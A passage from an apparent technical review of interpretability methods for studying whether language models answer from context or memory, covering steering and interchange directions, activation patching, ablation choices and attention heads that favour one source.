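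If the authority direction were a general switch between document and memory, it would also work on other subjects. Shih and colleagues tested this on Qwen with questions about what objects are made of. The table gives the gap closure for each combination, again on the scale where a perfect swap scores 200%. The 74% for colours and the 68% above come from separate analyses.

| Questions tested | Direction fitted on colours | Direction fitted on materials |
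|---|---|---|
| Colours | 74% | 21% |
| Materials | 9% | 57% |

On materials, the colour direction did little better than the best of eight covariance-matched controls, which closed 4%. The material direction still had some effect on colours, beating its best control by about 20 percentage points. The two sets of prompts differed in more than their subject, so the drop may not be due to the subject alone.

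In another experiment, they kept the material direction but inserted coordinates measured on colour prompts. This closed 68% of the gap, compared with 8% when they broke the link between the inserted values and their level of authority. They describe this as a transfer of authority values between tasks. This transfer is less surprising than it sounds, because the colour prompts supply only a number and the material direction determines how the edit affects the model. Replacing each prompt's own value with the average for its level of authority worked about as well (70%), so the number seems to indicate little more than whether authority is high or low. They also chose the comparisons they report from a larger set after seeing the main result.

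For questions about states and countries, a direction could decode authority accurately yet have little causal effect at any single layer. A direction fitted on one of these subjects separated high from low authority on the other with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Swapping along it at any one of the 28 layers had an effect of at most 0.038, whereas changing the authority in the prompt altered the share of answers that followed the document by 0.45 to 0.49.

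That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the tests on colours and materials swapped eight layers, and single-layer swaps had smaller effects on colours too. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that repeated swaps might work here. Their change to the prompt is more convincing. When they added redundant statements, such as an instruction to output each candidate answer unchanged, the authority gap fell from 0.454 to 0.120 on countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 on states. A probe could still read the claim's authority almost perfectly, but authority had much less effect on the answer.

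### Adding more directions

One direction accounts for a third of the effect, so Shih and colleagues looked for others that might account for more of it. They took the differences between high- and low-authority activations on conflict prompts, subtracted the average difference, and extracted the main directions of the remaining variation. They fitted the directions on 36 subjects and tested them on 24 new ones. Swapping one, two, three and four directions achieved 0.33, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.84 of the full effect, respectively.

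The improvement from adding directions held on new subjects, but it didn't depend on correct labels. With shuffled labels, two directions did at least as well as with correct labels in all 99 trials, and four did so in 66. Some improvement is inevitable because each extra direction copies more of the other run's activation at the last token, and copying all of it would copy everything there that affects the answer.

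The shuffled directions may have done so well because of how the extra directions were built. With the correct labels, subtracting the average high–low difference removes much of the authority signal. After shuffling, high-minus-low and low-minus-high differences are about equally common, so their average is near zero and subtracting it removes very little. The shuffled directions could therefore have contained more information about authority than the correctly labelled ones. If so, the control doesn't show that the extra directions are unrelated to authority, but the experiment still can't establish that they are specific to it.

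### Training a direction on its effect

A researcher can also choose a direction by its effect on the model's answer. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this and provides the strongest evidence so far that one direction can control whether a model answers from context or from memory.

Each prompt contains a false statement as context, such as "The capital of France is London", an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it, and a question. Pair accuracy counts an item as correct only if the model answers "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to rely on it, so a model that always follows the context scores zero. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a pair accuracy of 95%.

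The researchers decided where to look by copying the outputs of whole attention layers at the last token between runs that differed only in the instruction. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. When they switched the model towards the document this way, the document's answer didn't become likely until after layer 24. This suggests that the earlier layers carry the decision to use the document and later layers retrieve the answer.

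They then trained a unit vector $u$ in the residual stream after layer 16. For a source run $s$ and a target run $t$ with opposite instructions, the edited activation is

$$\tilde h_t = (I - uu^\top)h_t + uu^\top h_s,$$

which is the interchange formula in another form. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted $u$ to minimise

$$J(u) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p\big(a_{s_n} \mid t_n, \tilde h_{t_n}\big),$$

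where $a_s$ is the correct answer for the source run. The loss is low if swapping the coordinate makes the target run give the source run's answer.

Unlike a mean difference, the trained direction depends on how later layers respond to the edit, so training can find an effect that the mean difference misses. Training also takes far more computation.

To test the direction, Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate by hand, to 6 for context and −6 for memory:

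$$h' = h + (c - u^\top h)\,u, \qquad c = \pm 6.$$

This intervention is closer to steering than to interchange, because every run replaces the natural values with the same two values. The direction was also applied to versions of Llama-3.1-8B that weren't used to find it.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Pair accuracy with the instruction | Pair accuracy with the coordinate set by hand |
|---|---|---|
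| Instruct, fine-tuned on the task | 95% | 83% |
| Instruct, unmodified | 45% | 73% |
| Base, with ten examples in the prompt | 25% | 88% |
| Base, fine-tuned on the task | 83% | 20% |
| Base, no examples | 0% | 0% |

The second and third rows are the most impressive because a direction found in the fine-tuned model controlled two versions without that training better than a written instruction did. The direction worked poorly on the fine-tuned base model, perhaps because that model's weights differed most from those of the model it came from. The base model without examples had not learned to follow instructions.

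The same procedure found a direction in Gemma-2 9B and another in Mistral 7B, and each worked across versions within its own family. Each family therefore has a direction with this role, but this doesn't show that all models share one.

Minder and colleagues also have some evidence about whether models use $u$ without intervention. Models that separated the two instructions more clearly along $u$ tended to follow them better. Across twelve combinations of model version and instruction format, the distance between the average coordinates under the two instructions had a correlation of 0.908 with pair accuracy.

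The direction was less effective when the model had to reason with the document. On the fine-tuned model, setting the coordinate by hand gave a pair accuracy of 77% on questions that need two steps and 37% on arithmetic problems whose context redefines part of the calculation. The written instruction gave 92% and 53%. Minder and colleagues note that both methods work better when the model can copy the answer directly.

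The paired prompts also differ only in the instruction, so the direction might represent an instruction to follow or ignore something, which the model doesn't need when it chooses a source unprompted. It is still unclear whether the direction affects other kinds of instruction-following. A good test would be to use prompts where the document conflicts with the model's memory, with no instruction about which to follow, and swap the coordinate along the direction between runs answered from the document and runs answered from memory.

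### How a swap can activate a dormant pathway

Training a direction on its effect carries a risk that mean differences mostly avoid. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate it with a network that has three hidden units. Given an input $x$, the network computes

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if changed.

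Let $x = -1$ stand for memory and $x = 1$ for context. The table shows the effect of copying different parts of the context run into the memory run.

| What is copied | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Third unit | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second unit | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
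| First and second units together | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Copying the component along the diagonal $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ changes the output to 1, as copying the third unit does, but leaves the third unit at −1. The two runs differ along the diagonal only because the first unit differs, and the edit spreads that difference over the first unit and the dormant second unit. This sets the dormant unit to 1, a value it never has in an unedited run. Copying both units in full leaves the dormant unit at zero, and the output does not change.

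The training objective can favour such mixtures even when one of the features has a real effect. In the earlier invented example, two features differ by 1 and 6, and the model uses only the one that differs by 1. Swapping along the used feature alone changes it by 1. Swapping along a direction tilted by 40° towards the unused feature changes the used one by about 3.5, because most of the edit now comes from the unused feature's larger difference. If a bigger change makes the desired answer more likely, training will favour the tilted direction.

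Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified attention heads that pass on the position of the repeated name, and found that the MLP layer between them, layer 8, contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in that layer's neurons so that swapping activations along it would make "John" more likely than "Mary".

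| What they swapped | Reduction in the right name's lead | Share of predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the relevant heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
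| Whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The lead is the difference in logits between "Mary" and "John", so a reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed. The MLP layer's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations can't influence anything later in the model. If the trained direction were genuine, removing the part of it in those dimensions should have made no difference, but doing so eliminated most of the effect. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

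They produced the same illusion with facts. Swapping the activation along one direction in an MLP layer changed the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, which doesn't affect the layer's output, and swapping the layer's whole activation had almost no effect. This may explain why Hase and others could edit a fact in weights that don't seem to store it.

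Whether this counts as an illusion depends partly on which units of the network one treats as basic. In the three-unit network, rotating the hidden space lets the diagonal direction take the place of the genuine one, and Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between them is artificial there. They argue that the distinction is more meaningful in a transformer, because the rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

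A trained direction is less likely to depend on a dormant pathway in the residual stream than in an MLP layer. Every update to the last token passes through the residual stream, so no earlier component's signal can bypass an edit at that position. This supports the result of Minder and colleagues, who trained their direction in the residual stream and also showed that copying complete attention outputs switches the answer. Their direction could still be tilted in a way that exaggerates the effect. Researchers can check any trained direction by swapping the whole activation that contains it. If swapping the direction has a large effect but swapping the whole activation has none, the direction probably depends on a dormant pathway.

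### Why copying is easier to induce than recall

Steering a model towards the document may also be harder or easier than steering it towards memory. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) compared the two in Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2.

They built their direction from 7,642 data points covering 27 relations. Each false answer appeared either in a relevant sentence, such as the statement that Elkhorn Ridge is on the continent of Americas, or in an irrelevant one, such as the statement that Americas is a popular source of heirloom seeds. The direction is the average activation for irrelevant sentences minus the average for relevant ones, so adding it should move the model towards answering from memory and subtracting it should move the model towards copying.

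The test of steering towards memory used authoritative false statements, which the models normally copied. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, adding 30 times the direction at the tokens of the false answer brought back the remembered answer on up to 66% of questions for Gemma, 74% for T5Gemma and 25% for OLMo. The test of steering towards copying used vague sentences that the models normally ignored, and subtracted 3 times the direction.

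Farahani and colleagues call copying easier to induce because it needed a smaller multiple of the direction, had little effect on fluency, and worked whether they edited the subject, the false answer or the last token of the prompt. The model went back to recall only when they edited the tokens of the false answer, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, rose sharply. Editing the other positions often stopped the model from copying but didn't bring back the remembered answer.

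Attention measurements in Gemma suggest why the position of the edit matters. After an edit at the false answer, later layers attended less to that answer and more to the subject of the question, and the output changed to the remembered fact. The edit seems to make the model treat the false answer as part of an irrelevant sentence and stop retrieving it. The paper argues that an edit at the last token comes too late because the model has already accepted the document by then. Copying, by contrast, needs only a stronger signal from the answer, which is still in the prompt.

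Although steering towards copying was "easier", it is unclear how often it succeeded. The caption of the paper's main figure gives peaks of 34%, 46% and 15% for induced copying on PopQA, lower than the figures for recall, but the text gives similar numbers for the models' recall before steering. The multiples of 3 and 30 are also hard to compare, because the best layers differed between the two tests and the direction may have a different length at each layer.

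The prompts probably also contributed to the asymmetry. They included an instruction to copy the answer from the context if it was there, and to use internal knowledge only if it wasn't. Steering towards copying therefore reinforced the instruction, while steering towards memory had to overcome it. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have shaped the boundary they studied. They also tested no model larger than 2 billion parameters.

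Intervening at the last token can sometimes restore recall. Minder and colleagues trained a direction that, applied there, produced both the document's answer and the remembered one on 73% of items in the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model is larger, and the direction came from instructions about which source to use, whereas the direction of Farahani and colleagues came from the relevance of a sentence. How hard it is to restore recall may therefore depend on the direction and the layer as much as on the model's preference for copying.

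## Activation patching one attention head at a time

Steering and interchange edit the residual stream, which sums the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers. To find which heads influence the choice of source, a researcher can copy one head's output from one run into another and measure how much the answer changes. This doesn't require a candidate direction, because the head's whole output vector is copied.

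### The procedure

Suppose a document states that the capital of France is Tokyo. In the donor run, an instruction tells the model to trust the document, and it answers "Tokyo". In the recipient run, the document and question are the same, but the instruction tells the model to doubt the document, and it answers "Paris".

1. Build many such pairs, with the same number of tokens in both prompts, and set some aside for step 7.
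2. Run both prompts and compute the logit difference, $\text{LD} = z_{\text{Tokyo}} - z_{\text{Paris}}$. Keep the pairs in which it is positive for the donor and negative for the recipient.
3. Save the output of every head at every position in the donor run.
4. Run the recipient prompt again, replacing one head's output at one position with the saved one, and let the later layers recompute.
5. Normalise the change in the logit difference:
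$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \text{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}.$$
6. Repeat this for every head, average over the pairs and rank the heads.
7. Measure the top heads again on the pairs set aside, and compare them with randomly chosen heads.
8. Patch the top heads together, adding one at a time.

A recovery $R$ of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the donor's preference. A negative value means the patch moved the answer further towards memory.

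### An invented example

Suppose the donor run has a logit difference of +3 and the recipient run has −2. Patching head A raises the recipient's logit difference to −0.5, so the recovery is $1.5/5 = 0.30$. The patch multiplies the odds of "Tokyo" over "Paris" by about 4.5, but counting changed answers would miss this because the model still answers "Paris".

Two other heads, B and C, do almost nothing alone.

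| Patched from the donor (invented) | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | 0 |
| Head A | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| Head B | −1.75 | 0.05 |
| Head C | −1.75 | 0.05 |
| Heads B and C together | +0.5 | 0.50 |

A researcher who patched only single heads would keep A and probably drop B and C, even though patching B and C together is the only edit in the table that changes the answer. This can happen when B and C are redundant in the recipient run, meaning that either one alone can keep the answer at "Paris". Testing every pair of heads would reveal B and C, but the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B form 523,776 pairs.

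In an informal experiment on a single pair of prompts, Qwen1.5-1.8B had to name the fruit missing from a list. Patching either of two heads in layer 12 alone recovered 17.2%, while patching both together recovered 74.8%.

### Which run to patch

Patching in the other direction can expose a redundant pair by making each head look important by itself. Suppose everything else in the invented model adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. Copying B's output from the memory run into the context run then lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.75, a drop equal to 45% of the gap. Copying both B and C lowers it to 0.5, a drop equal to 50% of the gap.

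Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain why patching in opposite directions can give different results. They call copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one denoising, and copying them the other way noising. If a behaviour needs both of two components (an AND gate), noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it. Denoising therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

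When context and memory conflict, neither run is corrupted, so it makes sense to patch in both directions. Patching activations from the context run into the memory run shows which heads can move the answer towards the document, and patching the other way shows which heads are necessary to keep the document's answer.

Backup heads, which normally contribute little to a task but take over when another head fails, make that other head look less necessary than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.3. A drop of that size is often still visible, but it could push the head well down the ranking.

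A high recovery also doesn't mean that the computation happens in the patched head. A late head's input in the donor run already includes what earlier heads computed, so copying its output can restore the answer even if it only passes their result on.

### Choosing the prompts and the metric

A patching experiment can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts contain the same document but different instructions, the experiment finds heads that respond to the instruction or carry its effects. It finds heads that carry the document's city if one document says "Tokyo" and the other says "Rome", whether or not those heads influence which source the model uses.

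*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows how strongly patching results depend on how the prompt is changed. One of its tasks was the choice between "Mary" and "John" that Makelov and colleagues later used. Earlier work had found three main heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name to the output, and four that steer those heads away from the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda patched each head and counted it as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they changed only the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three copying heads. When they changed the first mention of each name instead, most versions of the test detected all three, but none detected the four steering heads.

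Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of making the second prompt. One replaces a word with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the word's embedding, which is convenient when no matching word exists. In GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. In the name task, the copying heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the right name, but under noise they gave 26% and 21% to the two names. Restoring the four steering heads recovered 49% of the logit difference under noise and 104% under replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, and they recommend replacement where possible.

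They prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer because probability can hide heads that work against that answer. In one test, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One head known to suppress the name scored −0.022, which missed the detection threshold of −0.027. The logit difference has no such floor, and they detected the head when they used it.

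However, a patch that only damages the model's recall can still raise the logit difference. In the invented example, a patch that destroyed all preference between "Tokyo" and "Paris" would raise it from −2 to 0, a recovery of 0.40, which is higher than head A's. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers' logits separately. If the logit for "Paris" falls and the logit for "Tokyo" doesn't rise, the patch may only have disrupted recall.

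Heads that oppose an answer also complicate step 8. A group of top-ranked heads can have a recovery near or even above 1 because the researcher left out the opposing heads, which are part of the full mechanism.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablation doesn't need a donor run, but the researcher has to choose what replaces the head's output.

| Ablation | Replacement | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
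|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Simple, needs no other data | The model may never produce this value |
| Mean | The head's average output over a set of prompts | Keeps what the head always writes | Depends on the set of prompts |
| Resampled | The head's output on a random other prompt | A value the model really produces | May carry misleading information about that prompt |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched prompt | Changes only what differs between the prompts | Needs a suitable pair |
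| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Limits damage from misleading values | Needs training for each component |

Counterfactual ablation is the same operation as patching from a paired prompt. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can hurt performance: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts information that makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in an incoherent state. Only the effect of deletion measures how much the model relies on the component.

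Optimal ablation also removes all the information a component carries about the prompt, so any further damage from zero, mean or resampled ablation must come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating GPT-2 Small's heads and MLP layers on the name task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from the three common methods came from spoofing. Zero ablation's ranking of components by importance was also the least similar to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resampled ablation.

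In one published experiment, the result depended on whether a head's output was zeroed or replaced with its mean. The author trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that is active when a word or phrase repeats. To find the head that drove it, the author ablated that layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences containing a repetition. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a simple link between the head and the feature. But replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%, and no other head drove the feature either.

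The author concluded that the link was an artefact of zero ablation, since a head's output is never exactly zero in training. But the mean came from the same repetition sequences. If head 3 writes nearly the same vector on all of them, its average output still contains whatever activates the feature, and mean ablation would miss a real contribution. An average that included text without repetitions could help settle whether the link is real. Similarly, in research on answer sources, an average over context runs alone would preserve the context signal, so the average should cover equal numbers of context and memory runs.

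Some researchers still choose zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes a head's output as a constant average plus a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. The study used zero ablation because mean ablation often hardly distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head in the sense that removing its whole output hurts performance. The varying part matters more for studying how a model chooses between context and memory, so paired patching or a balanced mean is better suited to that question.

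### All effects or only the direct path

An ordinary patch measures a head's total effect, including the changes it causes in later components. Path patching limits the change to one route by passing the head's new output to one chosen component and keeping every other component's input as it was.

The simplest case is the direct path from a head to the output. The researcher adds the change in the head's output to the final residual stream and holds all later heads and MLP layers at their recipient values. If $a^D$ and $a^R$ are the head's outputs in the two runs, and layer normalisation is treated as a fixed scaling, the direct effect is proportional to

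$$(w_{\text{Tokyo}} - w_{\text{Paris}}) \cdot (a^D - a^R).$$

Heads that write the answer tend to have larger direct effects than heads that change what later heads attend to, so a researcher looking for what selects the source should start with total effects.

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical in an ordinary sweep. Head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might do so directly while B reads A's result and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the residual stream first, then single components, and using path patching last to test which components interact.

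### Exact patching or a gradient estimate

Exact patching needs a separate run for every head, position and pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the logit difference in the recipient run:

$$\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{recipient}} \approx (a^D - a^R)\cdot \nabla_a \text{LD}.$$

One backward pass gives the gradients needed to estimate the effect of patching each head. The estimate is proportional to the size of the change, so it can be badly wrong when the model's response is nonlinear.

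The estimate often ranks the most important heads well. In Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between estimated and exact effects, and a 95% overlap between the two top-20 lists. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, so the order of the weaker heads is unreliable.

How closely estimates match exact patching also depends on the code. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) compared estimates with exact patches of all 1,600 heads in a model, at ten decisions on one document. The correlation was 0.84 with a correct implementation but 0.36 with one that cut the gradient at every layer.

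*AtP* (2024) identifies two ways in which the gradient can miss an important head. First, attention weights near 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes in a query or key, so the gradient is almost zero even if the full patch would change where the head attends. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them fixes this. Second, positive and negative effects can cancel in the gradient, in which case randomly dropping some of the gradient's paths can reveal the head. The gradient can also miss redundant heads. In the invented example, a small change to B or C alone would probably have little effect, so the estimate for each would be small.

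Attribution patching's errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, and that components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have large errors on another. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) screens all heads with the gradient, then corrects for curvature only in those whose estimates look unreliable. For a first search in a large model, a gradient estimate followed by exact patching of the top heads seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the researcher also patches a random sample of the rest.

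### Checking the ranking

Even a simple ablation of one attention head can affect the others if the edit is made at the wrong point. An attention layer joins its heads' outputs into one vector, then multiplies it by the output matrix $W_O$, which mixes them. A researcher has to edit a head's part of the vector before this multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that made the edit afterwards and so removed a slice of every head's contribution.

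Huang compared the two versions on GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and no head was in the top five for both.

Using the correct version, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The ranking of heads was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two sets of examples.

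The heads were less clearly specific to copying. Their effect on arithmetic was smaller than their effect on copying, but random sets of heads showed a gap at least as large 7.8% of the time, and 27.4% of the time in a larger rerun. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where zeroing a head may disturb almost any task. Anyone who finds heads for choosing a source should therefore test them on unrelated questions too.

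Most of this would not have shown up in accuracy. The model got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic ones, so accuracy would hardly change if copying got slightly worse, and it couldn't fall at all on arithmetic.

### When the evidence for a head comes apart

Passing these checks may not be enough to give a head a role, such as "the head that decides to use the document". Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how much evidence such a claim needs, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits such as odd or even, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. Each had 25 prompts.

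Quirke distinguishes four properties of an attention head and its output. The head is necessary if zeroing it damages one task more than the others. Its output is decodable if a probe can read the task from it. The damage is reversible if restoring the head's own output at the prompt tokens repairs the task. The output is transferable if moving it to another prompt makes the model perform the original prompt's computation.

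The first three properties were common. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, zeroing the best five heads mainly damaged the intended task. Probes on the five heads' outputs identified the task with 0.76 to 0.93 accuracy. The table shows single heads for which the damage was largely reversible. Transfer is the change in the log-probability of the original prompt's answer when the head's output is patched into a prompt that requires a different computation.

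| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Layer 0, head 0 | 82% (second half of prompt) | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 8, head 11 | 95% (second half of prompt) | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |
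| Mistral, comparison | Layer 8, head 1 | 95% | No more than in controls |

Moving the Qwen head's output from an addition problem to a subtraction problem made the addition answer more likely, but the effect was even larger when both prompts required the same operation. The move therefore seems to have carried over general information about the original prompt. Without the same-operation control, the result could have been mistaken for a transfer of "addition". None of the heads or groups of heads that Quirke tested passed the transfer test.

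Reversibility is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. Restoring a head's output at every token would undo the ablation by construction, so restoring it at some tokens shows when the model depends on the head but gives little evidence of what the head carries. The evidence for necessity relies on zero ablation, which risks spoofing, and two of the heads in the table are in layer 0.

The negative results on transfer also have limits. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task, and doesn't report confidence intervals for these effects. It's unclear whether the test could have detected a transferable state. Adding a known task direction to Qwen raised its success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. Quirke claims that some of the four properties can occur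 without the others, not that transferable states don't exist.

### What a head search can find

Patching avoids the cancellation that can occur when differences are averaged into a single direction, because it uses each pair's own difference and measures whether the answer moves towards that pair's document. In the earlier example with capitals and authors, a head that writes the source coordinate would have a positive recovery on both kinds of question, so the average would also be positive. A head that writes a large difference the model doesn't use would have a recovery near zero.

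Patching can also find heads whose outputs cancel in the residual stream. Copying a head's whole output avoids the dormant pathways that can make tests of a single direction misleading.

But a high recovery doesn't show what information the head's output carries. In the France example, it might be the word "Tokyo", a signal to use the document, or the instruction to trust it. All three differ between the donor and the recipient, and any of them could produce a recovery of 0.30. The head's attention weights are a clue, but they show only which positions it reads from.

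A transfer test like Quirke's could help show what the head carries. The researcher would take the head's output from the France run that answered "Tokyo" and patch it into a run in which the document names Charles Dickens as the author of *Hamlet* but the model answers "Shakespeare" from memory. The patch should make "Dickens" more likely if the head carries a general signal to use the document, and "Tokyo" more likely if it carries the city. For comparison, the researcher would also patch in the same head's output from a France run that answered "Paris".

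## Which attention heads serve context and which serve memory

In a knowledge conflict between a remembered answer, "Paris", and an answer given in the context, "Tokyo", an attention head can favour the remembered answer by making "Paris" more likely or "Tokyo" less likely. This table uses invented values to show how four heads might contribute directly to the logits of the two answers.

| Head (invented) | Added to "Tokyo" | Added to "Paris" | "Tokyo" minus "Paris" |
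|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from the document | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Recalls the fact | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Suppresses the document's word | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Copies and recalls | +2 | +2 | 0 |

Ranking heads by the difference in the last column doesn't distinguish a head that recalls the fact from one that suppresses the document's word, and it misses a head that serves both memory and context. Most studies that sort heads into "memory" and "context" rank them by a difference of this kind.

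### An early memory head

The earliest of these studies, from 2023 and early 2024, used models that are small and old by current standards, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) paired countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Each prompt stated the false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London," and then asked for the country's capital. Pythia-1.4b gave the true capital 43% of the time and the false one 26% of the time. Most of its other answers repeated the country's name.

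They computed each head's direct contribution to the logit difference on 200 prompts, half answered from context and half from memory. Contributions varied between batches, but some heads consistently favored one answer. They then multiplied these heads' value vectors by a constant and kept the heads with the strongest effect. The memory head was head 7 of layer 15, and the in-context head was head 14 of layer 19.

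Multiplying the memory head's values by a negative number raised the share of answers taken from the document from 26% to 86% and lowered the share from memory from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the memory head raised the share from memory only to 50%, and strengthening the in-context head raised the share from the document by only 12 points.

A negative multiplier makes the head write the opposite of its usual output, so this test is closer to steering than to ablation. The edit also changed the form of the answers. The number beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, more than 90% of the total. The edited model was repeating the document's whole sentence, so the memory head may normally suppress copying as well as supply the true capital.

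The head's weights suggest that it specialises in geography. When Yu and colleagues decomposed its OV matrix, many of the words it promoted most were place names and nationalities. On CounterFact, a set of facts about many subjects, the same multipliers lowered the share of both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. Using a different sample of prompts, they also found a head in layer 11 that had a similar effect on capitals but no clear theme in its weights. The first head is therefore more likely to matter for recalling capitals than to control the use of memory in general.

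### Heads that suppress the document's answer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that heads can favour a true answer without promoting it. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", built from 10,000 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly when no false statement came first. They worked mainly on GPT-2 small and repeated the work on Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 preferred the false answer on 96% of the prompts, though the word "Redefine" probably raised that figure.

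The logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at every layer, was used to see where each answer first appeared. In early layers the true answer was strongest at the subject, "iPhone", and the false answer was strongest at "Google". At the last token the logits of both answers grew through the layers, and the false answer's logit was the larger one after layer 5. Attention contributed more to this difference than the MLP layers did.

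All the highly active heads, including those that favoured the true answer ("Apple"), attended to the false answer in the prompt ("Google"). The heads that favoured "Apple" did so mainly by lowering the logit of "Google". Multiplying a few of their attention weights substantially strengthened the true answer.

Such a head might make "Google" less likely because it conflicts with what the model remembers. Or it might make any word the model is about to repeat less likely, true or false, which researchers call copy suppression. The title of *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) raises this question about the work on competing mechanisms. Prompts with a false document can't answer it, because the copied word is always the wrong one. A better test would use the prompt "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by" and strengthen the same heads. If "Apple" became less likely, the heads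 would be suppressing copies in general, and it would be misleading to call them factual.

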